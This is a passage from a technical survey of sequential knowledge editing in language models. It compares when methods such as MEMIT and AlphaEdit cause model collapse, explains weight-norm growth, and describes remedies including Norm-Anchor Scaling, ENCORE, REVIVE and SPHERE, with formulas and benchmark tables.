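Later work moved to longer sequences of edits and newer models, often Llama-3-8B. Four studies from 2026 give comparable figures: *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues), the work of Liu, Zhu and colleagues on very long sequences, the *Rethinking* paper on batch and sequential editing, and *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues). The last two come from the same group. The table gives the number of edited facts at which each method failed.

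| Study | Facts per step | Sign of failure | MEMIT | RECT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | GLUE scores near zero | 3,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | 1 | CounterFact score below 60 | 400 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, *Rethinking* | 1 | Sharp fall in edit success and sentiment accuracy | 2,000 | – | 2,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, *Geometry-Aware* | 1 | Editing scores at zero | – | – | 2,000 |

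AlphaEdit withstands far more edits than MEMIT in the first two rows, and *MetaKE* (2026) reports the same ordering. After 3,000 edits to Llama-3 in batches of 100, MEMIT and RECT were near zero on several tasks, while AlphaEdit was much more stable. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that methods begin to decline at different points on Llama-3.1-8B, though every method it covers eventually declines.

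However, the reported collapse point varies between studies. It is 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 edits for AlphaEdit and ranges from 400 to 3,000 for MEMIT.

### What moves the collapse point

MEMIT lasted for 3,000 facts when editing in batches of 100, but only 400 when editing one fact at a time. Each batch changes the weights once, so the batched edits amount to 30 weight changes and the single edits to 400. The corresponding counts for AlphaEdit are 80 and 4,000. Neither the number of facts nor the number of weight changes gives a fixed limit, and the two studies define failure differently.

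Liu and colleagues tested the effect of batch size in the *Geometry-Aware* paper. Because earlier papers had used inconsistent batch sizes and a single fixed order, they made 10,000 edits in batches of 1, 20 or 200 facts and averaged the results over three orders. On Llama-3-8B with CounterFact, RLEdit (which trains a second network, as MEND does) had an efficacy of zero with single edits and 64.2% with batches of 20. AlphaEdit also fell to zero with single edits and recovered with larger batches. On GPT-J, batch size made almost no difference to AlphaEdit's efficacy, which was 83.7% with single edits and 83.5% with batches of 20.

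Models differ in how many edits they can take before collapsing, as the contrast between Llama-3-8B and GPT-J also shows. Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran AlphaEdit through all 20,877 edits of their CounterFact list, one at a time. Llama-3-8B's combined score fell below their collapse threshold of 60 at 4,000 edits. Qwen2.5-7B finished the list with a score of about 69, so by the same criterion it ended the run without collapsing.

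CounterFact edits are probably more disruptive than zsRE edits because their answers are deliberately false. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, Zhang and colleagues measured generalisation of 56.9% on CounterFact and 85.7% on zsRE. Differences in scoring alone can't explain this gap, because zsRE has the higher result despite its stricter scoring rule.

Models collapse even sooner when the edits are harder. Yang and colleagues collected facts that had each ruined a model in a single ROME edit, then applied them in sequence with other methods. With nearly every combination of method and model, the model collapsed within dozens of edits. Longer texts are also difficult. In *ManiEdit* (2026), each edit teaches the model a passage of free text instead of a triple, and with existing methods, performance on three GLUE tasks collapsed rapidly in runs of around 500 edits.

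Liu, Zhu and colleagues treat a score below 60 as the sign of failure. The score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and locality on CounterFact, not a measure of general ability. CounterFact only compares two answers, so a model that produces noise still passes about half the tests. After the full list of MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8B scored 50.95, 50.95 and 49.05 on the three measures, which looks like partial success. On zsRE, where the right answer has to come first, it scored below 1 on all three. A threshold of 60 is therefore just above the score of a completely broken model. It also cannot separate a broken model from one whose answers the edits merely failed to change, since the unedited Llama-3-8B, which still gives the old answers, would score about 12.

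General ability can fail after a different number of edits. In the MEMIT run that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, GLUE scores held steady for about 1,000 edits, then dropped quickly and were close to zero by 2,000. The collapse point is therefore about 1,000 edits if one counts the start of the drop, or 2,000 if one counts the end.

Locality is also a poor warning of collapse. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two single edits to GPT-2 XL. One assigned an Apple product to Microsoft and passed its locality test, but perplexity rose to 6,275 and accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell to 55%, barely above guessing. The other changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto and failed its locality test, yet perplexity was a normal 68 and PIQA accuracy was 71%. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend checking perplexity, which takes little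 compute, and treat values above 1,000 as collapse.

Whether an edited model counts as collapsed can depend on the test. Judged by its CounterFact score, Qwen2.5-7B had not collapsed after more than 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit, but in Anand's test the instruction-tuned version scored at chance on MMLU after only 1,000. The two experiments may also differ in their settings.

These factors do not explain every disagreement. With single CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit crossed the threshold of 60 at 4,000 edits in one study but had already reached zero at 2,000 in another. Zero is the more severe failure, so reaching it should have taken more edits. Edit order or numerical precision may explain the difference, but neither paper establishes the cause.

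### Long sequences without collapse

Earlier studies suggested that collapse was almost inevitable. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) concluded that most methods could make only dozens of edits without harming the model, and that 10,000 sequential edits with ROME or MEMIT left it completely broken.

More recent results are better. In the *Rethinking* paper, Liu and colleagues modified MEMIT so that each new edit gives the same weights as solving for all the edits so far in one batch. They made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, one at a time. Between the first thousand edits and the last, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.5% on MMLU and from 83.0% to 81.5% on sentiment. Edit success fell gradually from 98.8% to 91.3%.

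*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) extends the range to 30,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, where three methods largely kept their GLUE scores while others degraded rapidly. One of the three, RLEdit, had scored zero in the single-edit test on the same model. In *HiEdit*, most baselines dropped sharply on general tasks after 5,000 edits, but the paper's own method was close to the unedited model on most tasks after 10,000.

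Long sequences of edits damage a model's general ability under many conditions when made with the standard versions of MEMIT, RECT and AlphaEdit. The modified MEMIT is an exception, even though its edits are also dense.

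## Growth of the edited weights and overfitting to edited facts

The norm of an edited weight matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, tends to rise with each edit, and it can rise enormously in runs that end in collapse. In one long run by Zhang and colleagues, it rose about 200-fold, from 105.51 to 20,946.66. Two groups have proposed that this growth ruins the model, and both have tested the idea by limiting the growth.

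### What one edit adds to the norm

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*) calculates how much a single edit changes the norm. It starts from the simplified formula behind the 2-by-2 example (with $C = I$), $\Delta W = \delta\,k^T/\|k\|^2$, where $\delta = v_{new} - v_{old}$ is the value change.

The squared norm of the edited matrix expands like the square of any sum:

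$$\|W + \Delta W\|^2 = \|W\|^2 + \|\Delta W\|^2 + 2\langle W, \Delta W\rangle$$

The last term multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. Since $\Delta W$ is a column times a row, its squared norm is $\|\delta\|^2/\|k\|^2$. The product $\langle W, \Delta W\rangle$ equals $\delta^T W k/\|k\|^2$, and $Wk$ is simply the old value. The edit therefore adds $(\|\delta\|^2 + 2\,\delta\cdot v_{old})/\|k\|^2$ in total. The numerator is what remains of $\|v_{old} + \delta\|^2$ after subtracting $\|v_{old}\|^2$, which gives, for edit number $n$,

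$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{new}\|^2 - \|v_{old}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

An edit increases the matrix's norm if the new value is longer than the old one, and decreases it if the new value is shorter. In the 2-by-2 example, the first edit replaced a value of length 1 with one of length 2, which explains the rise from 2 to 5. With the real key covariance, the same equation holds for a rescaled matrix $WC^{1/2}$ and a rescaled key $C^{-1/2}k$.

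This equation does not include the number of altered entries, and making an edit sparse would not obviously slow the growth. When $C = I$, ROME's dense change has the smallest norm of any change that maps this key to this new value, so a sparse change that does the same must have a norm at least as large.

### How growth feeds on itself

In practice, the norm of the edited matrices grows, although nothing in the equation forces it to. It rose at every step when Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT and AlphaEdit for their 2025 paper on lifelong editing. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports the same for a range of weight-changing editing methods and for fine-tuning confined to a few matrices.

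The growth can also speed up. The old value is $Wk$, so it gets longer as the matrix grows. The search for the new value starts from the old one and adds a correction, so the new value gets longer too. Growth accelerates if the new value lengthens faster than the old. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured both at several points in a sequence and fitted straight lines:

$$\mathbb{E}\|v_{new}\|^2 \approx s_{new}\|W\|^2 + b_{new}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|v_{old}\|^2 \approx s_{old}\|W\|^2 + b_{old}$$

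The measured slope was consistently larger for new values, but no derivation is given for this. A plausible reason is that later layers normalise the residual stream, so once the stream has grown, a correction must be larger to have the same effect on the answer.

If $1/\|k\|^2$ is roughly a constant $K$, substituting the two lines into the equation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|W_n\|^2 \approx R\,\mathbb{E}\|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad R = 1 + K(s_{new} - s_{old}) > 1$$

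The norm grows like compound interest. If $R$ is 1.01 and we ignore the constant, the norm is about 7 times its original size after 400 edits and about 145 times after 1,000. If each edit instead added 1% of the *original* squared norm, the norm would be only 3.3 times its original size after 1,000 edits.

The argument assumes that key lengths stay roughly constant, which they did in the measurements, and that the two linear relationships continue to hold as the matrix grows. It also assumes that an edit writes its value exactly into one layer, whereas the team tested the prediction with MEMIT, which writes approximately and spreads its edits over several layers. Even so, the logarithm of the norm rose almost linearly with the number of edits on both Llama-3 and GPT-J, as expected for exponential growth.

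The *Rethinking* paper by Liu and colleagues seems to contradict this. It proves upper limits on the norm that are far below exponential: linear growth for standard MEMIT, logarithmic growth for methods that also protect the keys of earlier edits, and a fixed ceiling for the paper's own modified MEMIT. But the proof assumes that the residual, the gap between a fact's target value and the matrix's current output, never exceeds a fixed length. That assumption rules out the feedback loop. Liu and colleagues note that residuals can grow along with the weights near collapse, and they use this to explain the explosive growth they observe there. The two analyses are compatible if the norm grows slowly while residuals stay stable and explodes once they do not. This fits one of Liu and colleagues' runs, where the norm under a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits jumped at around 6,000 edits,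 just as sentiment accuracy and edit success fell sharply.

Their modified MEMIT avoids the loop, but its guarantee holds only if the target values stay fixed. An editor can ensure this by computing the targets with the original weights, so that weights enlarged by earlier edits don't affect later targets. On Qwen3-8B, the norm of layer 4 rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000, and the norms of the other four edited layers rose by less.

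### Overfitting to the edited facts

Gupta and colleagues point to another fault in the search for the target value. Gradient descent keeps raising the probability of the new object long after it is the model's top answer. Unedited Llama-3-8B assigns an average probability of 0.49 to facts learned in training, while facts edited into it get much higher probabilities. The table compares the standard search with one that stops early (described below), averaged over 1,000 single edits.

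| Method on Llama-3-8B | Probability of edited fact, standard search | With early stopping | Seconds per edit, standard search | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 0.99 | 0.61 | 7.65 | 1.86 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.41 | 8.71 | 3.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.75 | 0.33 | 9.44 | 3.43 |

The team calls this overfitting and suggests that it is one reason edited models lose general ability. A very confident answer about Gazi University doesn't in itself harm anything else. The harm probably comes from the size of the value change, since raising a probability to 0.99 takes a larger change than raising it to 0.5, and a larger change affects other facts more.

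### Importance hacking

In Gupta and colleagues' account, the enlarged matrix also reduces the influence of the rest of the network. The model predicts the next word from the residual stream, to which every module adds a vector. If a few of these vectors become much longer than the others, the sum points mostly in their direction. For example, if two vectors of length 1 are at right angles and their sum is normalised to length 1, each contributes a component of length 0.71. If the first vector grows tenfold, the second's component falls to 0.10, so the second has little effect on the prediction even though its original length has not changed.

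Gupta and colleagues edited 10,000 facts into layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, then ran the model on 30,000 Wikipedia passages. They measured the norm of each module's output as a share of the total across all modules. Layer 8's MLP accounted for about 1% before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. The norms of the edited matrices roughly doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT, while those of the unedited layers did not change.

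Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". They argue that the enlarged layers override the others, which helps the model produce the new answers but also suppresses information that unrelated tasks depend on. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* adds that weight growth is not necessarily a concern in general, but is especially harmful when confined to a few matrices.

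### Norm-Anchor Scaling

Liu, Zhu and colleagues break the feedback loop by fixing the length of every target value. Before any real editing, their method, Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS), computes target values for 1,000 random facts on the unedited model and takes their typical length, $\tau = (\mathbb{E}\|v_{new}\|^2)^{1/2}$. This is about 5.3 for Llama-3-8B and 63 for GPT-J. During editing, the usual search produces a target $\hat v$, and NAS rescales it before the weight change:

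$$v_{new} = \frac{\tau}{\|\hat v\|}\,\hat v$$

The direction stays the same and only the length changes. This takes one extra line of code and no measurable time.

With the new value's length fixed, the recursion becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\|W_n\|^2 \approx (1 - K s_{old})\,\mathbb{E}\|W_{n-1}\|^2 + K(\tau^2 - b_{old})$$

A larger matrix still produces a longer old value, but the equation subtracts the old value's squared length, and no positive term grows to offset it. The squared norm therefore settles towards $(\tau^2 - b_{old})/s_{old}$, provided that $Ks_{old}$ lies between 0 and 1, as it did in the measurements.

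Most of the headline results combine NAS with AlphaEdit. The table gives scores after all 20,877 CounterFact edits, made one at a time.

| Model | Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Unedited | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| | AlphaEdit with NAS | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unedited | 12.6 | 15.3 | 86.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 84.6 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
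| | AlphaEdit with NAS | 90.4 | 55.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 15.1 | 17.6 | 83.7 |
| | AlphaEdit | 62.7 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| | AlphaEdit with NAS | 98.7 | 90.7 | 60.8 |

NAS helps most where AlphaEdit alone fails. On Qwen2.5-7B, which did not collapse without it, NAS makes less difference and generalisation drops slightly. The zsRE results are similar. After 19,086 edits, NAS raised efficacy on Llama-3-8B from 22.3% to 93.2%, but on Qwen2.5-7B efficacy was 97.3% without NAS and 96.8% with it.

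NAS also preserved most of Llama-3-8B's general ability, as measured by five GLUE tasks and MMLU. Most scores stayed stable through all 20,877 edits, although the score for spotting paraphrases declined noticeably. With MEMIT, RECT, AlphaEdit and PRUNE (another method that limits each weight change), scores fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits.

NAS is weak on locality. Llama-3-8B edited with it scored 60.4 on neighbouring facts, much closer to the 50 of a broken model than to the 89.8 it scored before editing. Controlling the norm doesn't stop edits from affecting similar keys.

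Limiting the weight change instead of the target seems to be less effective. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that such limits do not stop the loop, because the target can still get longer with each edit and the matrix keeps moving towards it. Liu and colleagues tested four filters of this kind on Llama-3-8B, using a version of AlphaEdit that does not protect earlier edits. One of them, RECT, makes each change sparser by setting its smallest entries to zero. All four filters delayed collapse but stopped helping within a few hundred edits.

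### ENCORE

Gupta and colleagues built ENCORE on top of MEMIT, with one remedy for each of the faults they describe.

The first is early stopping, in which ENCORE ends the search for a target value once the new object is the model's top answer after every random opening. The search often runs a few steps past that point, and the team tuned the number of extra steps for each model and dataset. Stopping early cut editing time by 39% to 76%, depending on the model and method.

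The second remedy adds a penalty on the size of the weight change, $\lambda_n\|\hat W - W\|^2$, to MEMIT's preservation and memorisation terms. The problem still has an exact solution, which is MEMIT's formula with the last factor changed to $(\lambda C + K_1K_1^T + \lambda_n I)^{-1}$. MEMIT's preservation term allows large changes in directions that ordinary keys rarely use, because those changes barely increase it. The new term penalises change in every direction, regardless of how often ordinary keys use it.

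After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, the scores were as follows. Generation entropy falls when a model's text becomes repetitive.

| Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Generation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| With norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

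The penalty preserves most of the edits but leaves the text as repetitive as MEMIT's. Early stopping restores the text's variety but does much less to preserve the edits.

ENCORE also kept general ability close to the original model's over the 10,000 edits, as measured on MMLU and five GLUE-style tasks. On Llama-2-7B, the norm penalty alone produced nearly all of this benefit, while Llama-3-8B needed both remedies. The tests used only 100 questions per task, so a loss of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

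ENCORE's benefit depends on the setting. On GPT-2 XL, its combined score was 74.6, against 74.2 for plain MEMIT. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B, plain MEMIT had higher efficacy than ENCORE after 10,000 edits (96.5% against 93.2%). When Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran ENCORE on WikiBigEdit, a long stream of real changes to Wikidata, with one fact per step, it collapsed at around 25,000 edits. By 32,541 edits, its average score was 3.8, compared with 63.5 when NAS was added.

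### Does growth cause collapse or accompany it?

Norms rise as models get worse, but this is weak evidence that norm growth causes the damage, because anything that builds up over a sequence of edits will correlate with the damage. The two interventions are much better evidence. NAS is the cleaner one because it changes only the length of the target value, and this prevents a collapse that would otherwise occur.

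NAS does not seem to make individual edits less effective. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 single edits, each on a fresh copy of Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit's combined score was 88.0 without NAS and 89.4 with it. Among the quarter of edits that NAS shrinks most, MEMIT lost about one point and AlphaEdit lost nothing. The exact anchor length hardly matters between 4.64 and 5.95, since all the anchors in that range gave scores of 83 to 84 after 4,000 edits.

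An experiment on edit order supports the same conclusion. The team sorted 4,000 CounterFact edits by how large a weight change each would make in the original model. When AlphaEdit began with the largest, its score after 1,500 edits was 54.7, compared with 82.8 when it began with the smallest. With NAS, the scores were 87.7 and 84.9. The two models had received different facts by then, so differences in how hard the facts were to edit may explain part of the gap. But NAS would be unlikely to close the gap if the size of the weight changes didn't matter.

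The growth therefore does damage, at least with single edits to Llama-3-8B, but how it does so is less certain. Longer target values make the matrix larger, which could cause the edited layer's output to overwhelm that of other layers. They also make each value change larger, which increases the leak into other facts. NAS limits both effects, so it doesn't show which one causes the damage. Scaling the enlarged matrices of a collapsed model back to their original norm would help separate the two, because some general ability should return if the other layers were only being overwhelmed.

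Norm growth also doesn't fully explain the damage. In the ENCORE experiments, AlphaEdit only doubled the norm, and layer 8's share of the total stayed at 7%, yet Llama-3-8B still lost general ability, and its efficacy after 10,000 edits was 72.7%. Early stopping alone raised efficacy to 88.4%. Doubling the norm may be enough to do harm, but norm alone doesn't predict how severe the harm will be across methods or models. MEMIT increased the norm tenfold, yet on Llama-2-7B it ended with a higher combined score than AlphaEdit (67.9 against 56.7).

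NAS does not prevent collapse with every method either. On Llama-3-8B, it suppressed the explosive growth under MEMIT, but the model still fell below the collapse threshold, after 1,500 edits instead of 400. ENCORE's norm penalty did not transfer well to other methods. When Gupta and colleagues added it to EMMET on Llama-2-7B, a mild penalty made general ability worse, and a stronger one left it about the same while lowering the editing scores. They found no comparable benefit for AlphaEdit, which already has a penalty of this kind. They describe a trade-off in which a strong enough penalty would always protect the model, but only by preventing it from learning the edits.

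Growth in the norm may also be partly a symptom. Zhang and colleagues protected the matrix's dominant singular directions, the input and output directions with the largest scaling factors, and this also restrained the norm's growth, although they never targeted it.

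## Damage to important directions, and whether dense edits can last

A weight matrix stretches some inputs a great deal and shrinks others to almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues argue that long runs of edits ruin a model by disturbing the few directions that its matrices stretch most. Their remedy, REVIVE, keeps edits out of those directions, and several other methods protect something similar. These methods all make dense edits, so how long those edits last is a good test of whether density causes collapse.

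### Singular directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^T$$

Each piece takes the part of the input along its input direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along its output direction $u_i$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions, so the pieces work independently. The dominant directions are those with the largest singular values.

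A small matrix shows the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = 3\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix triples the length of an input along $(1, 1)$ and doesn't change the length of one along $(1, -1)$. Zhang and colleagues call the sum of the singular values the energy, so the first piece holds three quarters of this matrix's energy.

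### Three experiments on Llama-3-8B

In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt MLP matrices from only the components holding the top 5% of the energy. The model recovered about 62.6% of its original performance on four GLUE tasks. Some of that performance may not come from the retained components, because the residual stream carries information past an MLP even when the MLP adds little.

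They then split the pieces into ten groups, each with a tenth of the energy, and added random noise of a fixed norm along one group's input directions at a time. The noise caused sharp losses in the two most dominant groups and had little or no effect in the last three. Noise along the output directions gave a similar pattern.

The singular values alone can't explain this difference, because if inputs were equally likely to point in any direction, noise of a given norm would disturb the output by the same average amount in every group. But ordinary inputs probably lie mostly along the dominant directions. If so, those directions overlap with the ones that MEMIT's key covariance $C$ already partly protects.

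The third experiment tracked a collapse in progress over 2,000 MEMIT edits, made in 20 rounds of 100. After each round, the team compared the dominant directions with the original ones. The directions turned gradually and were nearly at right angles to the originals by round 20. AlphaEdit turned them more slowly. After 10,000 edits, no dominant direction had a similarity of 0.3 or more to any original one, where 1 means identical.

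The timing fits the explanation only loosely. GLUE scores began to drop after round 10, but the dominant part of the matrix as a whole did not change sharply until about round 15. The rotation may also be a consequence of norm growth. An edited matrix is the original plus the accumulated changes, so once the changes are much larger than the original, they determine the dominant directions. In a GPT-J run, 2,000 MEMIT edits raised the norm of one matrix from 106 to 5,590.

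### How REVIVE filters an edit

REVIVE takes the weight change from any editing method and removes the parts that involve dominant directions. If the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the $k$ dominant output and input directions, the filtered change is

$$\Delta W_{safe} = (I - U_kU_k^T)\,\Delta W\,(I - V_kV_k^T)$$

The right-hand factor removes the change's effect on any input along a dominant direction, and the left-hand factor keeps the change from altering the output along a dominant output direction. By default, REVIVE protects the directions that hold the top 10% of the energy. It recomputes the SVD before each weight change, which adds about 2% to MEMIT's running time on Llama-3-8B.

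In the small matrix above, suppose that the key $(1, 0)$, which currently returns $(2, 1)$, should return $(2, 3)$. The simplest edit changes a single entry. Filtering it to protect the direction $(1, 1)$ gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta W_{safe} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5&0.5\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The one-entry edit changes the output for the dominant input $(1, 1)$ from $(3, 3)$ to $(3, 5)$. The filtered edit leaves that output unchanged but alters all four entries. Filtering also weakens the edit, since the key $(1, 0)$ returns $(1.5, 1.5)$ instead of its target. It weakens the edit less in a real matrix, where the protected directions hold a much smaller share of the energy.

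The table shows Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The scores use CounterFact's lenient rule, under which a broken model gets about 50.

| Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| RECT | 60.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 |
| PRUNE | 60.0 | 55.7 | 48.6 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| RECT with REVIVE | 92.7 | 80.0 | 63.1 |
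| PRUNE with REVIVE | 80.6 | 69.5 | 54.8 |

The filter also works on MEND. After 1,000 single zsRE edits to GPT-J, MEND's efficacy was zero without REVIVE and 81.2% with it.

These results show that the filter prevents collapse, but protecting the right directions may not be the only reason. The filter also makes each weight change smaller by removing part of it. In the GPT-J run, REVIVE held the norm to 163 after 10,000 edits, whereas the norm grew 200-fold under plain MEMIT. PRUNE is a partial control because it limits the largest singular value of the weight changes regardless of direction. The model still collapsed under PRUNE, which favours an explanation based on direction. However, Norm-Anchor Scaling prevents collapse under AlphaEdit by controlling only the length of the target values.

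The two explanations are compatible. The disturbance to an ordinary input depends on both the size of the accumulated change and how much of the input lies in the directions that change affects, so reducing either one reduces the disturbance.

### AlphaEdit and the null space of sampled keys

AlphaEdit also restricts the directions that an edit can use, but it finds them from data instead of from the weights. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the input directions along which those keys have almost no component, which form their approximate null space. If $P$ is the projection onto this space, a weight change multiplied by $P$ leaves the output for every sampled key almost unchanged. This constraint is stricter than MEMIT's, which only penalises changes to such outputs.

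Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, give the resulting formula as

$$\Delta W = R\,K_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ contains the new keys and $R$ the value changes they need. The matrix $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, so AlphaEdit protects those too, unlike standard MEMIT. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on the size of the change.

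Zhang and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's eventual collapse to its sample of Wikipedia facts. These facts show which directions factual recall uses, but general abilities may depend on others. All edits also have to share the directions the sample leaves free, and a long sequence of edits can crowd them.

### SPHERE and the spread of neuron weights

SPHERE starts from a different property of the matrix. Each row of a weight matrix holds the weights of one neuron. If we scale every row to length 1, the rows become points on a sphere in many dimensions. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, suggest that a model stays stable as long as these points are spread evenly. They measure the spread by hyperspherical energy:

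$$HE = \sum_{i\neq j} \|\hat w_i - \hat w_j\|^{-s}$$

where $\hat w_i$ is the scaled row and $s$ is a positive constant. The energy is low when the points are well separated and rises when they cluster. (It has nothing to do with the singular-value energy in REVIVE.)

The team made 5,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B with each of six methods. Most collapsed well before 3,000 edits, and drops in editing scores coincided with rapid shifts in hyperspherical energy. AlphaEdit lasted longest and preserved the spread best. The link between energy and editing scores is a correlation, and much else changes during a collapse.

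Liu and colleagues also prove that a large change in this energy means the model's outputs must change by at least a certain amount, assuming small weight changes and inputs at right angles to one another. The reverse doesn't hold, so a model can be damaged even if its energy stays the same. For example, rotating all the rows together would change nearly every output but preserve the distances between rows, and therefore the energy.

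SPHERE's method is closer to REVIVE than its motivation suggests. It multiplies each weight change by $I - \alpha UU^T$, where $U$ holds the top eigenvectors of $W^TW$ and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to suppress them. Those eigenvectors are the dominant input directions from the SVD of $W$, and hyperspherical energy does not appear in the formula. The "S" in the name stands for "sparse", which describes the space of directions that remain, but the weight changes are still dense.

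SPHERE, added to AlphaEdit, kept Llama-3-8B close to its original performance on four general tasks, including GSM8K, through 15,000 edits, while the baselines fell towards zero. SPHERE's editing results depend heavily on the dataset. Under the strict top-answer rule, its efficacy after those edits was 90.0% on zsRE but only 52.9% on CounterFact, compared with 86.6% and 4.4% for AlphaEdit alone. Locality on CounterFact fell from 18.1% in the unedited model to 5.0% with SPHERE.

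Liu and colleagues stopped at 5,000 edits on Qwen2.5-7B because all the methods collapsed beyond that point. This conflicts with the work on Norm-Anchor Scaling, in which AlphaEdit made more than 20,000 single edits to the same model without the model falling below the collapse threshold. That threshold used lenient scoring, which may explain part of the difference.

### Superimposed noise

Cao and colleagues concentrate on how edits interfere with one another. They write a single edit as $\alpha\beta^T$, a column times a row. The activation vector $\beta$ determines how strongly an input triggers the edit, and the influence vector $\alpha$ is what the edit then adds to the output. A question about one edited subject should trigger only the edit for that subject, but it also triggers many others slightly. The team calls the combined effect superimposed noise. For edit $e$, with key $k_e$,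 it is

$$\text{noise}_e = \Big\|\sum_i \Delta_i k_e\Big\|^2 - \|\Delta_e k_e\|^2$$

which expands into a sum of terms of the form

$$(k_e^T\beta_i)\,(\alpha_i^T\alpha_j)\,(\beta_j^Tk_e)$$

The outer factors are the overlaps between keys that make any edit leak. The middle factor shows whether two edits push the output in the same direction. When they do, their leaks are more likely to add up than to cancel.

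When Cao and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B, efficacy fell as noise rose, and dropped sharply once noise passed a certain level. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's activation overlaps were much smaller than MEMIT's, which helps explain why AlphaEdit lasts longer. However, AlphaEdit doesn't address the middle factor.

DeltaEdit extends AlphaEdit. Before each edit, it measures how much the accumulated changes already disturb the new key. If the disturbance is well above its recent average, DeltaEdit restricts the search for $\alpha$ to directions orthogonal to those that earlier edits write to. It always leaves at least a quarter of the output dimensions available.

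Zhang and colleagues compared DeltaEdit with REVIVE on Llama-3-8B after 3,000 single CounterFact edits, again with lenient scoring.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 93.8 | 84.8 | 64.4 |
| DeltaEdit | 98.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 99.4 | 93.5 | 64.4 |

DeltaEdit improved locality by 14 points and left generalisation about the same. REVIVE improved generalisation but not locality, so protecting the dominant directions evidently does not stop edits from affecting similar facts. On zsRE, DeltaEdit's scores were almost identical to AlphaEdit's. Cao and colleagues attribute this to zsRE's more varied objects, which make edits less likely to push in the same direction.

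The four methods protect different parts of the matrix:

| Method | Directions it protects | Where it finds them | Side of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Those that known facts and earlier edits use | Keys of sampled facts and past edits | Input |
| REVIVE | Dominant singular directions | The current weights | Input and output |
| SPHERE | Dominant singular directions | The pretrained weights | Input |
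| DeltaEdit | Those that earlier edits write to, as well as AlphaEdit's | Accumulated weight changes, as well as AlphaEdit's keys | Output, as well as input |

### Lifelong normalisation

The longest sequences of edits come from methods that don't protect a fixed set of directions. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each new edit using the statistics of all the edits so far, a technique called lifelong normalisation. It handles a batch of edits in four steps.

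1. It runs the model on each question with its new answer. At the position of the answer, it records the key $h$ that enters the MLP's output matrix and the gradient $v$ at the matrix's output, which shows how the output should change to make the answer more likely.
2. It updates a running mean $\mu$ and a running standard deviation $s$ for every entry of these vectors, covering all edits since the start of the sequence.
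3. It subtracts the mean from each vector and divides by the standard deviation. For the gradient, this gives $\tilde v = (v-\mu)/s$.
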